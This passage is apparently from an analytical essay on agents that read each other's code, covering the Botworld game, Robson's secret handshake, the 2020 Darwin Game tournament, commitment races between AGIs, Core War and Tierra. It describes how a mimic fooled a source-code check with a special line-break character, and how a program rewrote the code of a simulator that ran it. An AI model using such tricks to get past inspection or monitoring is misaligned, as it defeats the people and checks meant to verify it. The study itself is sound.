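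Programs that rewrite themselves are also harder to check, and nearly all programs in Botworld do this. The machine deletes each instruction from the program register as it executes it, so a program that needs to run more than once has to be copied back from another register, and it can copy back a different program instead. If A needs B to stay peaceful for two steps, A has to trace B's program through the first step and then check what B has loaded for the second.

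When chance affects what happens, a single simulation is only one sample. A low-gain robot should leave if the probability of attack is above one third. A program that attacks a third of the time has a 1.7% chance of getting through ten simulated meetings without attacking, so ten peaceful runs are good evidence that the robot should stay. They don't show that the program is harmless, because a program that attacks a tenth of the time would pass the same test 35% of the time. Ten runs also take ten times as long as one.

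### The secret handshake

Recognizing a friendly agent can be much quicker than predicting what an unfamiliar one will do. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) showed how recognition could move a population out of a bad equilibrium. The paper deals with evolutionarily stable strategies, which a few mutants can't displace once nearly everyone follows them. Some games have several such strategies, and a population can be stuck in one that gives a lower payoff than another.

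In the Stag Hunt, for example, with the payoffs used earlier (1 for a hare, 4 each for a shared stag, 0 for hunting the stag alone), mutants that always hunt the stag do better than hare hunters only if they make up more than a quarter of the population.

In the strategy known as the secret handshake, Robson's mutant carries a signal that has no effect except to identify its carriers. The mutant hunts the stag with anyone who shows the signal and hunts hares with everyone else. If a share *x* of the population carries the signal, the mutant averages 1 + 3*x*, which is more than 1 however rare the mutant is.

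Because the signal costs nothing, a mimic can show it too. In the Stag Hunt a mimic has nothing to gain, since hunting a hare while its partner waits for the stag brings it 1 instead of 4. In the low-gain cell it has a great deal to gain. Suppose everyone leaves and gets 10, until some robots appear that stay with anyone who shows the signal and leave otherwise. Mimics then appear that show the signal and destroy whoever stays. If the signallers' share of the population is *h* and the mimics' share is *m*, the average payoffs are

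- signallers: 10 + 5*h* − 10*m*
- mimics: 10 + 10*h* − 10*m*.

Mimics always do better than signallers. Once there are more than half as many mimics as signallers, the signallers also do worse than robots that leave. After the signallers die out, the mimics destroy only each other, and robots that leave take over again. A handshake can therefore last where the predatory motive is negative, as in the high-gain cell, but it encourages mimicry where that motive is positive.

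Mimics may also be more likely to arise. *Efficiency and stochastic stability in normal form games* (Man, 2012) follows Robson's approach but assumes that mutations changing both signal and behaviour are far rarer than mutations changing only one. The first handshake needs both changes, but a signaller can start betraying other signallers through a change of behaviour alone.

An exact copy of a program can't follow a different rule, so comparing whole programs works when they are identical. But players who want to win something for themselves have a reason to make their programs differ, and then the check has to ignore some of the text.

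### The Darwin Game

That happened in a tournament held in October and November 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum. *The Darwin Game* (2020), by the organiser, lsusr, sets out the rules. Two programs play each other for at least 100 turns. Each turn, both choose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers add up to 5 or less, each program scores its own number, and otherwise neither scores. The obvious bargain is to take turns playing 2 and 3, for an average of 2.5 each. If one program always plays 3, the other can score 2 by playing 2, but scores nothing if it plays any higher.

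Players entered 33 of the 54 programs, and the organiser added the other 21, which were simple. Each program began with 100 copies in a common pool, and its share of the points in one round became its share of the pool in the next. A program could read its opponent's source code without using up a turn. If it met its own copy, it automatically got 2.5 points per turn.

The organiser modelled the tournament on an older game that one of the entrants, Zvi, had written about in 2017. In that game, a group of players agreed to cooperate with each other and attack everyone else. They nearly eliminated the competition, but one member played both sides and exploited the rest of the group. In 2020, a player called Vanilla_cabs proposed to prevent this by having each member's program check the others' source code. The members would cooperate until round 90, by which time they expected to have eliminated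 all non-members, and then fight among themselves.

For that last fight, each member could add a private section of code. The check compared everything before this section and ignored its contents, apart from making sure that they stayed separate from the rest of the code. The clones used even the private sections to cooperate. The sections' lengths and the round number determined which clone would start with 3, so the clones lost no turns working this out.

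Ten players pledged to join. Eight submitted clones and one submitted nothing. The tenth, Multicore, submitted a mimic. At least two others had also looked for ways to cheat. Vanilla_cabs had deliberately left a flaw in an early version to test who could be trusted to look for others. Only one of the three members who saw that version reported the flaw.

Multicore needed more than eight hours to beat the final check. The solution was an obscure character that the checking routine treated as the end of a line but the Python programming language did not. With this character in the right places, the checker found the alliance's standard code, while Python treated that code as one long comment, skipped it, and ran Multicore's own program.

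The final instalment of *The Darwin Game* reports the official results. A program called MeasureBot led for the first 20 rounds, and the mimic took over between rounds 21 and 40. The clones died out before their truce was due to end, and by round 1,208 the mimic was the only program left.

The mimic achieved this without attacking the clones. It was programmed to cooperate with them until round 90, and none of them survived that long. It broke the other half of the agreement, which was to attack outsiders. The clones and the outsiders wore each other down while the mimic stayed at peace with both, as an entrant explained in a comment on an earlier trial run in *The Darwin Game*.

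It is hard to tell how much of the victory came from mimicry. Multicore had also persuaded two friends to enter programs that gave in to the right opening moves, and the mimic could find those moves by simulating the programs. The free points for meeting one's own copy helped any program that got ahead early.

The result also depends on details of the tournament. *The Mutant Game* describes two programming errors that led the organiser to withdraw the first published results. Programs received their own last move instead of their opponent's, and the round number was always 0, so the clones' truce could never end. The clones won with those errors in place. The mimic won both the second run, which left out one entry by mistake, and the official run.

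Multicore suggested several reruns that would help separate the causes, such as leaving out the mimic, leaving out the organiser's programs, or playing 101 turns instead of 100. The extra turn could matter because, in the second run, one program gained an advantage late in the game that an odd number of turns would have turned into a penalty.

The tournament shows that a check written by capable players can fail. They knew about the betrayal in the older game and wrote the check specifically to prevent another, but one of their own members got past it within days. A single informal tournament can't establish how often such checks fail or whether mimics usually win. It also lacked anything like Destroy. A program that trusted the wrong opponent only lost points, so the tournament provides little evidence about how cautious robots in the two-robot cell should be.

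### When the simulated program strikes back

The entry missing from the second run was AbstractSpyTreeBot, a simulator by Zack M. Davis, who had published its code well before the deadline. It ran its opponent's program to predict the opponent's move. An instalment of *The Darwin Game* describes how MeasureBot exploited this. When another program ran it, MeasureBot searched for that program and replaced its move-choosing code with code that always played 0. MeasureBot could then play 5 every time and win by 500 to 0 over 100 turns.

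The organiser linked MeasureBot's early lead to this trick, but the trick can't have been necessary. MeasureBot rose to the top just as quickly in the second run, when its victim was absent. An entrant pointed out that meetings with the simulator would in any case have been only about 2% of its matches at the start, and that it did very well against the organiser's simple programs. In fact, MeasureBot was among the last four survivors of the run without the simulator and died in round 436 of the official one. (With one run of each kind, that may be chance.)

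The simulator had a second weakness, because it and its opponents could read each other's source code but not each other's working memory. To predict a move in turn 40, it would start a fresh copy of the opponent and give it the last move. A program that has just started but receives an earlier move can detect that it is in a simulation. One remedy is to replay the whole match from the beginning each time, which over 100 turns means simulating 5,050 moves instead of 100. A Botworld inspector doesn't have this problem, because it gets the memory along with the program.

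Time was short in the tournament too. The organiser guaranteed that a program was fast enough if it could make 10,000 moves in five seconds, or one every half a millisecond. A player called Taleuntum gave up on a simulator after working out that it couldn't test even two strategies against an opponent that used half the allowed time. Multicore's simulator tried every sequence of 2s and 3s for a few moves ahead, but it couldn't look far because each extra move doubled the number of sequences. One player published an opponent designed to exploit this limit, which kept playing 3 until the other side had resisted several times, then cooperated. A simulator that didn't look far enough ahead would find no gain from resisting, so it would always give in.

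Even the possibility of an attack discouraged simulation. The organiser disqualified any program that crashed the game, and a simulator could crash if its opponent contained a trap. Taleuntum lied to the alliance that such a trap was already in the tournament, and another member later admitted that they might otherwise have entered a simulator.

To save time, a Botworld robot A could do something similar to what AbstractSpyTreeBot did. It could copy B's instructions into its own program register and let its processor execute them directly, instead of following them as data. B's instructions would then act on A's memory. They could blank A's registers or write B's choice of command in place of A's. They might never return control to A's program, in which case A would in effect have become B.

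This could happen even if B means no harm. If a Botworld program makes an error, the machine blanks the robot's entire memory. Referring to a register that doesn't exist is an error, so a program written for a robot with ten registers could erase the memory of a reader with eight.

### Safer ways of reading

One precaution is to search an opponent's code without running it. An entry called RaterBot counted the 2s and 3s in its opponents' code to estimate how aggressive they were. Multicore checked for danger instead, and simulated only programs with at most two opening brackets. A program needs two brackets to define its two required parts, so a program within this limit has none left for calling other functions.

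No text search can detect everything, because Rice's theorem concerns a program's behaviour and a search checks only its wording. A program can evade a search for the name of a forbidden operation by assembling the name from fragments as it runs, as MeasureBot did. A player called philh replied that such disguises are easy to spot, and that a reader can refuse to run anything that looks suspicious.

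Such checks also reject harmless programs. Multicore's filter passed only the two entries by Multicore's friends. It rejected a program that only alternated between 2 and 3, because the code contained a decorative pair of brackets. Zvi, who had written about the older game, had written his own entry without randomness or code that loads other programs, so that simulators could safely read it and cooperate. He was sorry to learn that anyone had considered more than two brackets a serious risk.

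A second approach is for the reader to run the other program in isolation, where it can't reach the reader's memory. Taleuntum considered starting a separate copy of Python for each simulation, which would also have hidden the simulator from its opponent, but found that it would take too long. In Botworld, the reader gets the same isolation by following the other program's instructions as data, but this takes 50 instructions for each one followed.

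Isolation protects the reader but doesn't guarantee a truthful result, because a program that detects the compartment can behave well until it gets out. In Botworld, a program couldn't detect a perfect simulation, because it can examine only its own registers, and these would hold exactly what they would hold in reality. Python programs have many more ways to find out whether they are isolated.

A reader can rely on a proof that the other program will stay instead of running it, and one proof can cover every situation. The proof-based agents described earlier search for such proofs themselves, but the other player could also supply one, since checking a proof is usually much faster than finding it. A reader that relies on proofs has to reject even peaceful programs if nobody has a short enough proof for them. The proof must also correctly describe the machine that will run the program. A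 proof that used the clone checker's rule for where a line ends could have certified Multicore's mimic as a loyal clone.

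## Deciding what to reveal, what to hide and what to commit to

In Botworld, a robot can partly choose whether others can read it, whereas the earlier games fixed this in advance. It can carry shields, which stop an Inspect, or drop them. It can also keep secrets out of its memory or rewrite its program before another robot inspects it. As before, the results for the two-robot cell are calculations from its payoffs.

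### What openness can cure

War destroys things, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. James Fearon concluded in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that rational governments sometimes fight anyway for essentially two reasons. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to credibly promise to keep a bargain that both prefer to war.

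The two versions of the cell separate these causes. A high-gain robot does not want to attack a peaceful companion, so only doubt about the companion prevents peace. A copy of the companion's memory removes that doubt if the robot can interpret it in time. In the low-gain version, each robot already knows that the other would gain by attacking, so learning more about what the other wants won't help. A readable program can help only if it binds the robot running it and can respond to the other robot's program, as in a program equilibrium.

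A low-gain robot can't secure peace by binding itself alone. If it gave up its Destroy command, its companion would still get 20 by attacking it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes 2009 work by Renou in which players could rule out some of their own actions in advance. Such one-sided commitments improve the outcome of some games, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma none leads to mutual cooperation.

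In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each gave a reason to expect openness even when nobody requires it. Suppose robots have reliability ratings from 1 to 5, all equally common. A robot can prove its rating or stay silent, but it can't fake a different one. Companions reward each robot according to the rating they expect it to have. If every robot is silent, each gets the average reward, 3. The 4s and 5s do better by proving their ratings. The remaining robots then average 2, so the 3s prove their ratings too, and then the 2s do. Only the 1s stay silent, so companions can infer their rating. Economists call this process unravelling.

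In the cell, a companion only decides whether to stay, so robots may reveal less. A high-gain robot stays with silent companions as long as no more than 6/11 of them are hostile, so peaceful robots don't need to prove that they are peaceful. If the share is higher, peaceful robots disclose and companions leave the silent ones.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews known exceptions to unravelling. A robot's silence is weaker evidence that it is hiding something unfavourable if it might be unable to prove anything, or if providing proof would take substantial resources. Even a robot that could easily provide proof may stay silent if the evidence would help an enemy.

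### What else a memory gives away

A successful Inspect copies every register, so a robot can't show its peaceful program and withhold the rest. The copy might also reveal where the robot is taking its cargo, when it plans to put down its shield, or what input would make its program fail.

Suppose two high-gain robots part ways and get 10 each unless they disclose, and disclosure exposes a fatal flaw with probability *v*. A robot that discloses gets 22 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't, or 22(1 − *v*) on average. Disclosing is better than parting when *v* is below 6/11, the same limit as for staying with a suspicious companion. In the low-gain version, the limit is 1/3 if the programs would otherwise remain peaceful.

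A flaw is fatal only if somebody exploits it, and a reader that values peace at 22 wouldn't destroy its companion for 20. So *v* is the chance that a robot has a flaw multiplied by the chance that the flaw reaches a hostile reader. If 60% of robots have a flaw and half of those flaws reach a hostile robot, *v* is 30% and disclosing is worth 15.4.

A hostile robot can get a copy of another robot's state without inspecting that robot directly. A reader receives the copy in its input register, and a third robot that inspects the reader while the copy is there gets it too. A robot that reveals its state to a friend therefore depends on how well the friend protects its own memory.

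Shields add another difficulty, because Botworld has no shield that blocks Destroy but allows Inspect. A robot with one shield could drop it in step 1 and pick it up again in step 2 while its companion inspects it, but the companion could destroy it then instead. Being read adds less danger for a robot that had no shield, since anyone in the square could already destroy it.

Flaws also make silence harder to interpret. Of 100 high-gain robots, let 40 be peaceful and sound, 20 be peaceful with a flaw that would be fatal if they disclosed, and 40 be hostile. If none can disclose, a companion faces a 40% risk and stays, so all the peaceful robots get 22. If they can disclose, there is an equilibrium in which the 40 sound robots do so. Two-thirds of the silent robots are then hostile, so the companion leaves them, and the 20 flawed robots get 10 although they are as peaceful as before. (In another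 equilibrium nobody discloses and the companion stays with everyone.)

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) gives a general result about senders who don't want the other side to know everything, such as a worker whose employer would use the knowledge to offer the least the worker would accept. In some equilibria, these senders are worse off than if they had no evidence to disclose.

Governments face the same problem when they negotiate over weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for monitoring that reveals enough to show a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Their cases are the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers in the Cold War, and Iraq after the Gulf War. In an online appendix, they show that the main results still hold if both sides may arm.

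A version of this trade-off appears in the low-gain cell. Robot B reads A's program with probability λ, and stays unless it finds a planned attack. Whenever B reads the program, there is also a probability *k* that a third robot learns enough to destroy A. A's options are then worth

- peace: 15(1 − *k*λ)
- attack: 20(1 − λ) + 10λ(1 − *k*)
- leaving at once: 10.

Peace is at least as good as attack if λ is at least 1/(2 − *k*), and at least as good as leaving if λ is at most 1/(3*k*).

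| Chance that a reading is fatal (*k*) | Least visibility that deters attack | Most visibility that A will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 100% |
| 40% | 63% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 60% | 71% | 56% |

When *k* is above one half, any level of visibility high enough to deter A from attacking would also make it prefer to leave. Below one half, a range of levels deters A without making it prefer to leave, and that range widens as *k* falls. The most useful improvement may therefore be a way of reading that reveals intentions and little else.

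If arms control works the same way, it should be rare but possible. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that rivals can reach agreements even when relations are tense, although they too must balance transparency against secrecy. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that domestic political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible.

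### Disclosing on conditions

A robot at risk of exploitation could disclose information only to a companion whose program won't use it against the robot. DiGiovanni and Clifton show what such conditional disclosure can achieve, starting with an example about war. Country 1 proposes how to divide some territory, and country 2 accepts or fights. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak, and that it has a weak point in one of two places.

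They leave the payoffs general, so suppose the territory is worth 1, a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and country 2 is equally likely to be strong or weak. Country 2 wins 70% of wars if strong and 30% if weak. A strong country 2 expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war and rejects anything less, while a weak one accepts 0.2. If country 1 offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when country 2 is weak and gets 0.2 from a war when country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.5. Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and war follows half the time.

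Country 2 could admit inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also find its weak point. Country 1 would attack that point if it knew the location. It wouldn't attack on a guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. If the attack lowered country 2's payoff by 0.15, a strong country 2 that admitted inspectors would get an offer of 0.6 but end up with 0.45. It would do better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

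Both countries now submit binding programs that can read each other. Country 2's program discloses everything, but only to a program that will leave the weak point alone and offer 0.65 if country 2 is strong and 0.25 if it is weak. Country 2 gains 0.05 in either case, and country 1's average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.55.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for any number of players with private information. It again requires only that payoffs be feasible and individually rational. Players who punish a deviator may share their private information with one another, but they keep it from the deviator. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, for players who can't prove what they know, also required that nobody gain by pretending to have different information. DiGiovanni and Clifton don't need that condition because their players' disclosures can't be false.

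The theorem makes strong assumptions. Players must be able to prove their private information, read each other's commitments and bind themselves completely. They must also start with the same beliefs and share a random signal they all trust. The theorem's abstract devices recognize only the exact partner devices they expect, so DiGiovanni and Clifton extended Oesterheld's simulating program to cover disclosure as well as cooperation. With a small probability ε, that program acts without simulating the other player's program.

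A player can gain at most *u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by submitting something other than this program, where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. In the high-gain cell, where *u* is 22, the limit is about 0.45 when ε is 1% and about 5.2 when ε is 10%. As before, the method works only if programs can't distinguish a simulation from the real encounter.

Showing someone the program may also reveal the private information stored with it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the two in separate modules. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything its counterpart refused to disclose. Inspect in Botworld allows neither. DiGiovanni and Clifton also doubt that separately trained neural networks would understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. They say that no current AI system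 or human institution meets their assumptions. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* likewise warns that revealing source code may be impractical.

### Rewriting a program so that others can check it

An agent that expects an inspection can also make itself easier to read. Soares's Precommitment game rewards a robot, Rob, for doing this. Rob starts in its player's home square with an item worth 1. Another robot, Omega, stands in the next square with an item worth 100 and enough shields to survive the game. Omega will give up its item if it is sure that Rob will give up its own in the same step. Omega checks this by reading only Rob's first eight registers, which must be arranged in a particular way. It doesn't try to simulate Rob's huge program.

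The game lasts five steps, and a winning Rob plays them as follows.

1. Rob moves into Omega's square, then arranges its registers in the required form.
2. Rob waits while Omega inspects it.
3. Both robots drop their items.
4. Rob picks up the item worth 100.
5. Rob carries it home, and its player scores 100.

Because Botworld empties the command register at each step, a program that has already given its command can idle by looping until it finds that register empty. Omega looks for a stored command to drop the item, followed by an idling loop, a short program that issues the command, and a second idling loop. Rob may run anything after the second loop. With this arrangement, Omega needs almost no calculation to see that Rob will drop its item and do nothing else in that step. Omega rejects honest robots whose code is arranged differently, but it never trusts a robot that would cheat.

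Soares used the game to criticize AIXItl, a version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. If Rob runs AIXItl, AIXItl chooses only what goes into the command register. It could command every correct move and still fail, because it can't put the other registers into the required form. Training can't fix this, and unlimited AIXI would fail for the same reason.

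Some readers blamed the way Soares had connected AIXItl to the robot, and said AIXItl might win if its output could also rewrite the registers. Soares replied that the result would no longer be AIXItl, so the proofs about how well AIXItl learns wouldn't apply to it. To let AIXItl reprogram Rob without changing AIXItl itself, one reader suggested running it on a virtual machine and having it output a complete new program for Rob. Rob would save a backup of AIXItl, run the new program to the end and then restore the backup. The reader admitted that AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it could die, and that Omega might object to the register holding the backup.

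Other readers thought AIXI might learn from experience that some machine in the world behaves as it does, and that changing this machine changes what happens next. But AIXI would need to believe this before it first rewrote itself, when it had not yet observed what a rewrite does.

A more serious objection is that the winning robot's programmer knew the rules. An agent that can rewrite itself while it is still discovering them will probably break itself before it learns enough to win. The game shows that an agent whose memory others will read needs control over that memory as well as its actions, but it gives no reason to think the agent would learn to use that control.

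Wyeth and Hutter examine what happens when AIXI predicts its own actions along with everything else, though they don't analyse this game. Their "joint AIXI" uses one probability distribution for both, so it treats each action as evidence about what kind of world it is in. Even in a very simple environment, where each observation repeats the action just taken, there are sequences of actions for which the predictor never becomes reliably certain of this rule. Rescaling its probabilities so that they always add up to 1 fixes this in deterministic environments.

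In the proof of failure, an adversary chooses the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose those actions itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that joint AIXI is also probably too complex to belong to the class of processes it can model, so its own history may fall outside that class. Wyeth and Hutter prefer MIRI's version of AIXI, but they add that it isn't clear how that version would treat improvements to itself. It also remains an open question whether it could learn to win the Precommitment game.

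Soares also described a game in which nobody reads any code. Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit Omega after a long calculation that heats up Rob's processor. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if Omega defects. If Rob exploits a cooperative Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects whenever the processor heats up, it will cooperate with a Rob that never does the calculation. AIXItl can't stop calculating, so Omega defects and AIXItl gets 1.

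One reader suggested that Rob should run hot in every round and mostly cooperate, so that its temperature reveals nothing. With these payoffs, if Rob exploits Omega no more than half the time, Omega loses nothing by cooperating, and Rob can average up to 2.5. Soares replied that he had in mind an Omega openly committed to punishing heat. Against that Omega, running hot earns Rob only 1, so the outcome depends on whether Rob or Omega commits first.

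### The race to commit first

An agent can bind itself to a threat in the same way that Rob bound itself to a fair trade. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to Schelling, who argued in 1956 that an irreversible commitment can serve as a threat and benefit the player who makes it. It also cites Steven Brams's distinction between threats that deter, such as "If you attack me, I will attack you", and threats that compel, such as "drop your cargo or I will attack you". An agent can make both kinds of threat believable by making its program visible.

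Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes what may happen among agents that judge every choice by its expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent is a bully, because it will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and a coward, because it gives in to threats it believes. Two such agents will therefore each want to commit before the other does. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. An agent loses the race if it learns of the other's commitment while it is still free to respond, so "first" here doesn't refer to clock time.

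The low-gain cell becomes a game of Chicken if each player chooses between two programs. The fair program keeps the peace and accepts whatever the other demands. The demanding program has a 30% chance of destroying a companion that accepts this risk, and it leaves any other companion. Two fair programs get 15 each. When a demanding program meets a fair one, the demanding program gets 16.5 and the fair one gets 10.5. Two demanding programs both leave and get 10 each.

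If B's player reads A's program before choosing and sees that it is demanding, the best reply is the fair program, which earns 10.5 instead of the 10 from demanding too. A's demand succeeds because B's player can read it. If neither player can see the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each demands with probability 3/4, and they average about 11.6 instead of the 15 they would each get if both were fair.

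The option to leave protects B in this game because no threat can push its payoff below 10. If B couldn't leave, A could commit to destroying B 90% of the time if B accepted that risk and every time if B refused. B would still do better to accept, since its average payoff would be 1.5 instead of 0.

Kokotajlo is most concerned about commitments that two sides make in ignorance of each other. He imagines two AGIs that each decide to punish bullies severely but have slightly different ideas of a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and their commitments lock them into war. He answers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee this by arguing that an agent gains by committing before it has finished thinking. He also responds to the objection that such fights are rare among people, saying that an AGI could make extreme commitments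 more easily, by changing its code, and more credibly. He says he holds these claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is big.

One remedy is to accept an unfair demand only some of the time. If B accepts the demanding program three times out of four and otherwise leaves, A averages about 14.9 from demanding, slightly less than the 15 it could have had. This deters an A that learns B's policy before committing, but an A that has already committed can no longer respond.

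An agent could also choose not to look at others' commitments. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an agent can escape the influence of others' commitments by not simulating them until it has made its own. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still claimed that the method might prevent a disaster if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly. In the cell, two players who refuse to look return to the equilibrium where each demands three-quarters of the time.

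*Boomerang* proposes a compulsory delay before commitments become binding. At the end of the delay, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can base that decision on what the others decide. Two demanding robots could then foresee the clash and avoid it. But each would prefer the other to withdraw, so a delay alone might only postpone the race until the final decision. Someone also has to enforce the delay, and nothing in Botworld does.

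A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, agents can make clashes less harmful without changing what anyone demands. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed an early form of the idea in unpublished work in 2016.

Suppose two robots destroy each other, instead of leaving, when both make demands. Because a clash is now so harmful, the equilibrium rate of demands falls to 12.5%, and the players' average payoff is 14.44. If the players agree to replace destruction with leaving and keep their demands equally rare, the average rises to 14.59. But if they adjust to the milder clash, they demand 75% of the time again and average only 11.6. They therefore benefit from the agreement only if they also commit to bargaining as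 if a clash would still destroy them.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg, 2025) considers several kinds of commitment that could support such improvements. In one, players credibly reveal how they would have played by default, and then commit to act on that information. In some settings there are efficient ways to decide whether a safe improvement exists, but in others the problem is computationally hard. A player whose default was to give in would also have reason to hide it.

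## Testing the predictions by running programs against each other

The calculations so far assume that players find their best replies. One way to test this assumption is to let programs compete, copy the successful ones, and see whether the population reaches the predicted outcome. Nobody appears to have published such a test for robots that can inspect and destroy each other, but similar tests exist for several other simulated settings.

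### Core War

Core War began in 1984, when the computer scientist A. K. Dewdney described it in *Scientific American*. Two or more programs, called warriors, start at random places in a circular memory, usually of 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. They take turns executing one instruction at a time. Any warrior can read, overwrite or execute any cell. A warrior that tries to execute a cell of plain data stops running, and the last one running wins.

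In terms of the general test, *F* is always greater than *P*, because a warrior wins by killing its opponent and at best draws by leaving it alone. It can't leave, either. The analysis therefore predicts attack in every match, and players do write warriors to attack. What they have to decide is whether to look first. Warriors come in three main types:

- Bombers write data into memory at regular intervals without looking. Dewdney's early example, Dwarf, has four instructions and hits every fifth cell.
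- Scanners probe the memory until they find something, then attack that spot.
- Replicators copy themselves around the memory and run the copies, so an enemy has to kill all of them.

The machine's comparison instruction takes one turn, the same as dropping a bomb, but it checks two cells at once. If they differ, at least one of them isn't empty. Suppose the target is ten instructions long and doesn't move. A simple bomber repeats three instructions to drop each bomb, so it may need 800 bombs and 2,400 turns to hit the target. A simple scanner also repeats three instructions for each comparison, but it needs at most 400 comparisons and 1,200 turns to find the target.

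Even so, scanners usually lose to bombers. A bomber is small and hard to find, and its bombs leave non-empty cells in memory that a scanner mistakes for the enemy. Scanners usually beat replicators, which are easy to find because they take up a lot of space. Replicators usually beat bombers because they make copies faster than the bombs can kill them. Hobbyists call bombers stone, scanners scissors and replicators paper.

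No single program can be best in such a cycle, because each type has another that beats it. The only equilibrium is a mix of all three. Suppose bombers beat scanners 65% of the time, scanners beat replicators 80% of the time and replicators beat bombers 55% of the time, with no draws. In equilibrium, 60% of warriors are bombers, 30% are replicators and 10% are scanners, even though scanners win their favorable match by the largest margin. Each type's share is proportional to the winner's margin in the match between the other two. Scanners are rare because replicators beat bombers by only 10 percentage points, and bombers are common because scanners beat replicators by 60.

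Scanners look for the opponent's location and hardly ever try to work out what its code will do. Every opponent is hostile, so there is little to learn about its purpose, and analysing its code gives it time to attack. In the 1,000 turns a warrior might spend on this analysis, a simple bomber could drop 333 bombs, with about a 40% chance of hitting the warrior if it were ten instructions long and stayed still.

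### Evolving warriors with a language model

In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Sakana AI and MIT used Core War to study what happens when a language model keeps writing programs to beat earlier ones. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and report that larger models did not do noticeably better in preliminary trials.

The scoring gives each warrior an explicit incentive to kill its opponent. In a battle between two warriors, 2 points are spread evenly over 80,000 time steps, and the warriors still alive at each step split that step's portion. If both survive to the end, each gets 1 point. If one kills the other at step 20,000, the killer gets 1.75 points and the victim gets 0.25, so *F* − *P* is 0.75. The earlier the kill, the larger this difference.

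In the first experiment, the researchers evolved a specialist against each of 294 warriors written by people. The model wrote some programs and then altered them over 1,000 iterations. To keep the search from settling too early on one design, the researchers grouped the programs by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they touched, and kept the best in each group.

| Programs | Human warriors beaten |
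|---|---|
| One program written in a single attempt | 1.7% on average |
| Eight attempts, counting a win by any of them | 22.1% |
| All the specialists, counting a win by any of them | 89.1%, or 96.3% including draws |
| One specialist | 27.9% on average, including draws |

Almost any fixed program could therefore be beaten by a specialist, but that specialist did badly against most other programs, as one would expect in a game with no single best program.

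In the second experiment, evolution continued for several rounds, and each new warrior had to do well against the champions of earlier rounds. The researchers ran this 96 times, starting from a different human-written warrior each time, and tested the champions on 317 human-written warriors that the champions had not faced in training. Over the rounds, the champions did better against a wide range of opponents. One champion beat 80% of the human-written warriors and drew with another 4%.

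Champions from separate runs also became more alike in how they scored against the human opponents, though their code remained as different as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. But the effect is weak and appears only in the average over many runs. If the trend kept slowing in the same way, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

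Some cycles remained, in which one champion beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Their number fell by 77% when each champion had to face ten earlier champions instead of one. The training method explains much of this fall, because a warrior selected to beat only the latest champion may well lose to an older one, which is unlikely if it was selected to beat both.

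The best evolved warriors tended to start many processes while touching little memory. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread over more memory did better. One warrior combined replication with bombing, so the two types are not strictly separate. Kumar and colleagues warn that these results average scores against different opponents and are only a rough guide.

A simple statistical model given only a numerical summary of each warrior's code explained 46% of the variation in how many human-written warriors it could beat or draw with. A quick reading of the code therefore gives some indication of a warrior's strength, even where small changes can reverse a battle, but it is far from a reliable forecast.

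### Tierra, where nobody can overwrite anybody

In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, programs share one memory, as they do in Core War, and each can read and execute the others' code. But a program can write only in its own block of memory and in the block it has reserved for its offspring, so it can't destroy its neighbours as a Core War program can. When the memory fills up, the system removes programs, mostly the oldest and those that make many errors.

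Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, and random mutations changed its descendants. Parasites soon appeared. One had only 45 instructions, because it had lost the part that does the copying. To reproduce, it found a neighbour that still had this part and executed the neighbour's code. The parasite used its own processor time, so the host lost nothing directly. Competition for space harmed the host, because the shorter parasite could copy itself faster.

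Parasites could not eliminate their hosts without eliminating themselves, so the parasite and ancestor populations rose and fell in cycles. Later, 79-instruction hosts evolved resistance to the 45-instruction parasite. When Ray put the two together, the parasite multiplied a little and then died out. In some runs such hosts dominated for long periods, until a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance.

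Some hosts contained code that, when a parasite executed it, permanently took over the parasite's processor and used it to copy the host. A Botworld robot that ran a rival's instructions directly on its processor would face the same danger.

Removing the programs' power to destroy each other therefore ended the killing but not the exploitation. Programs in Tierra read each other to use what they found, a third purpose besides finding an enemy and predicting it. A designer could block this too. According to Kumar and colleagues, a successor to Tierra, Avida, gave each program a private memory, which closes the route that Ray's parasites used.

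### Populations of proof-based programs

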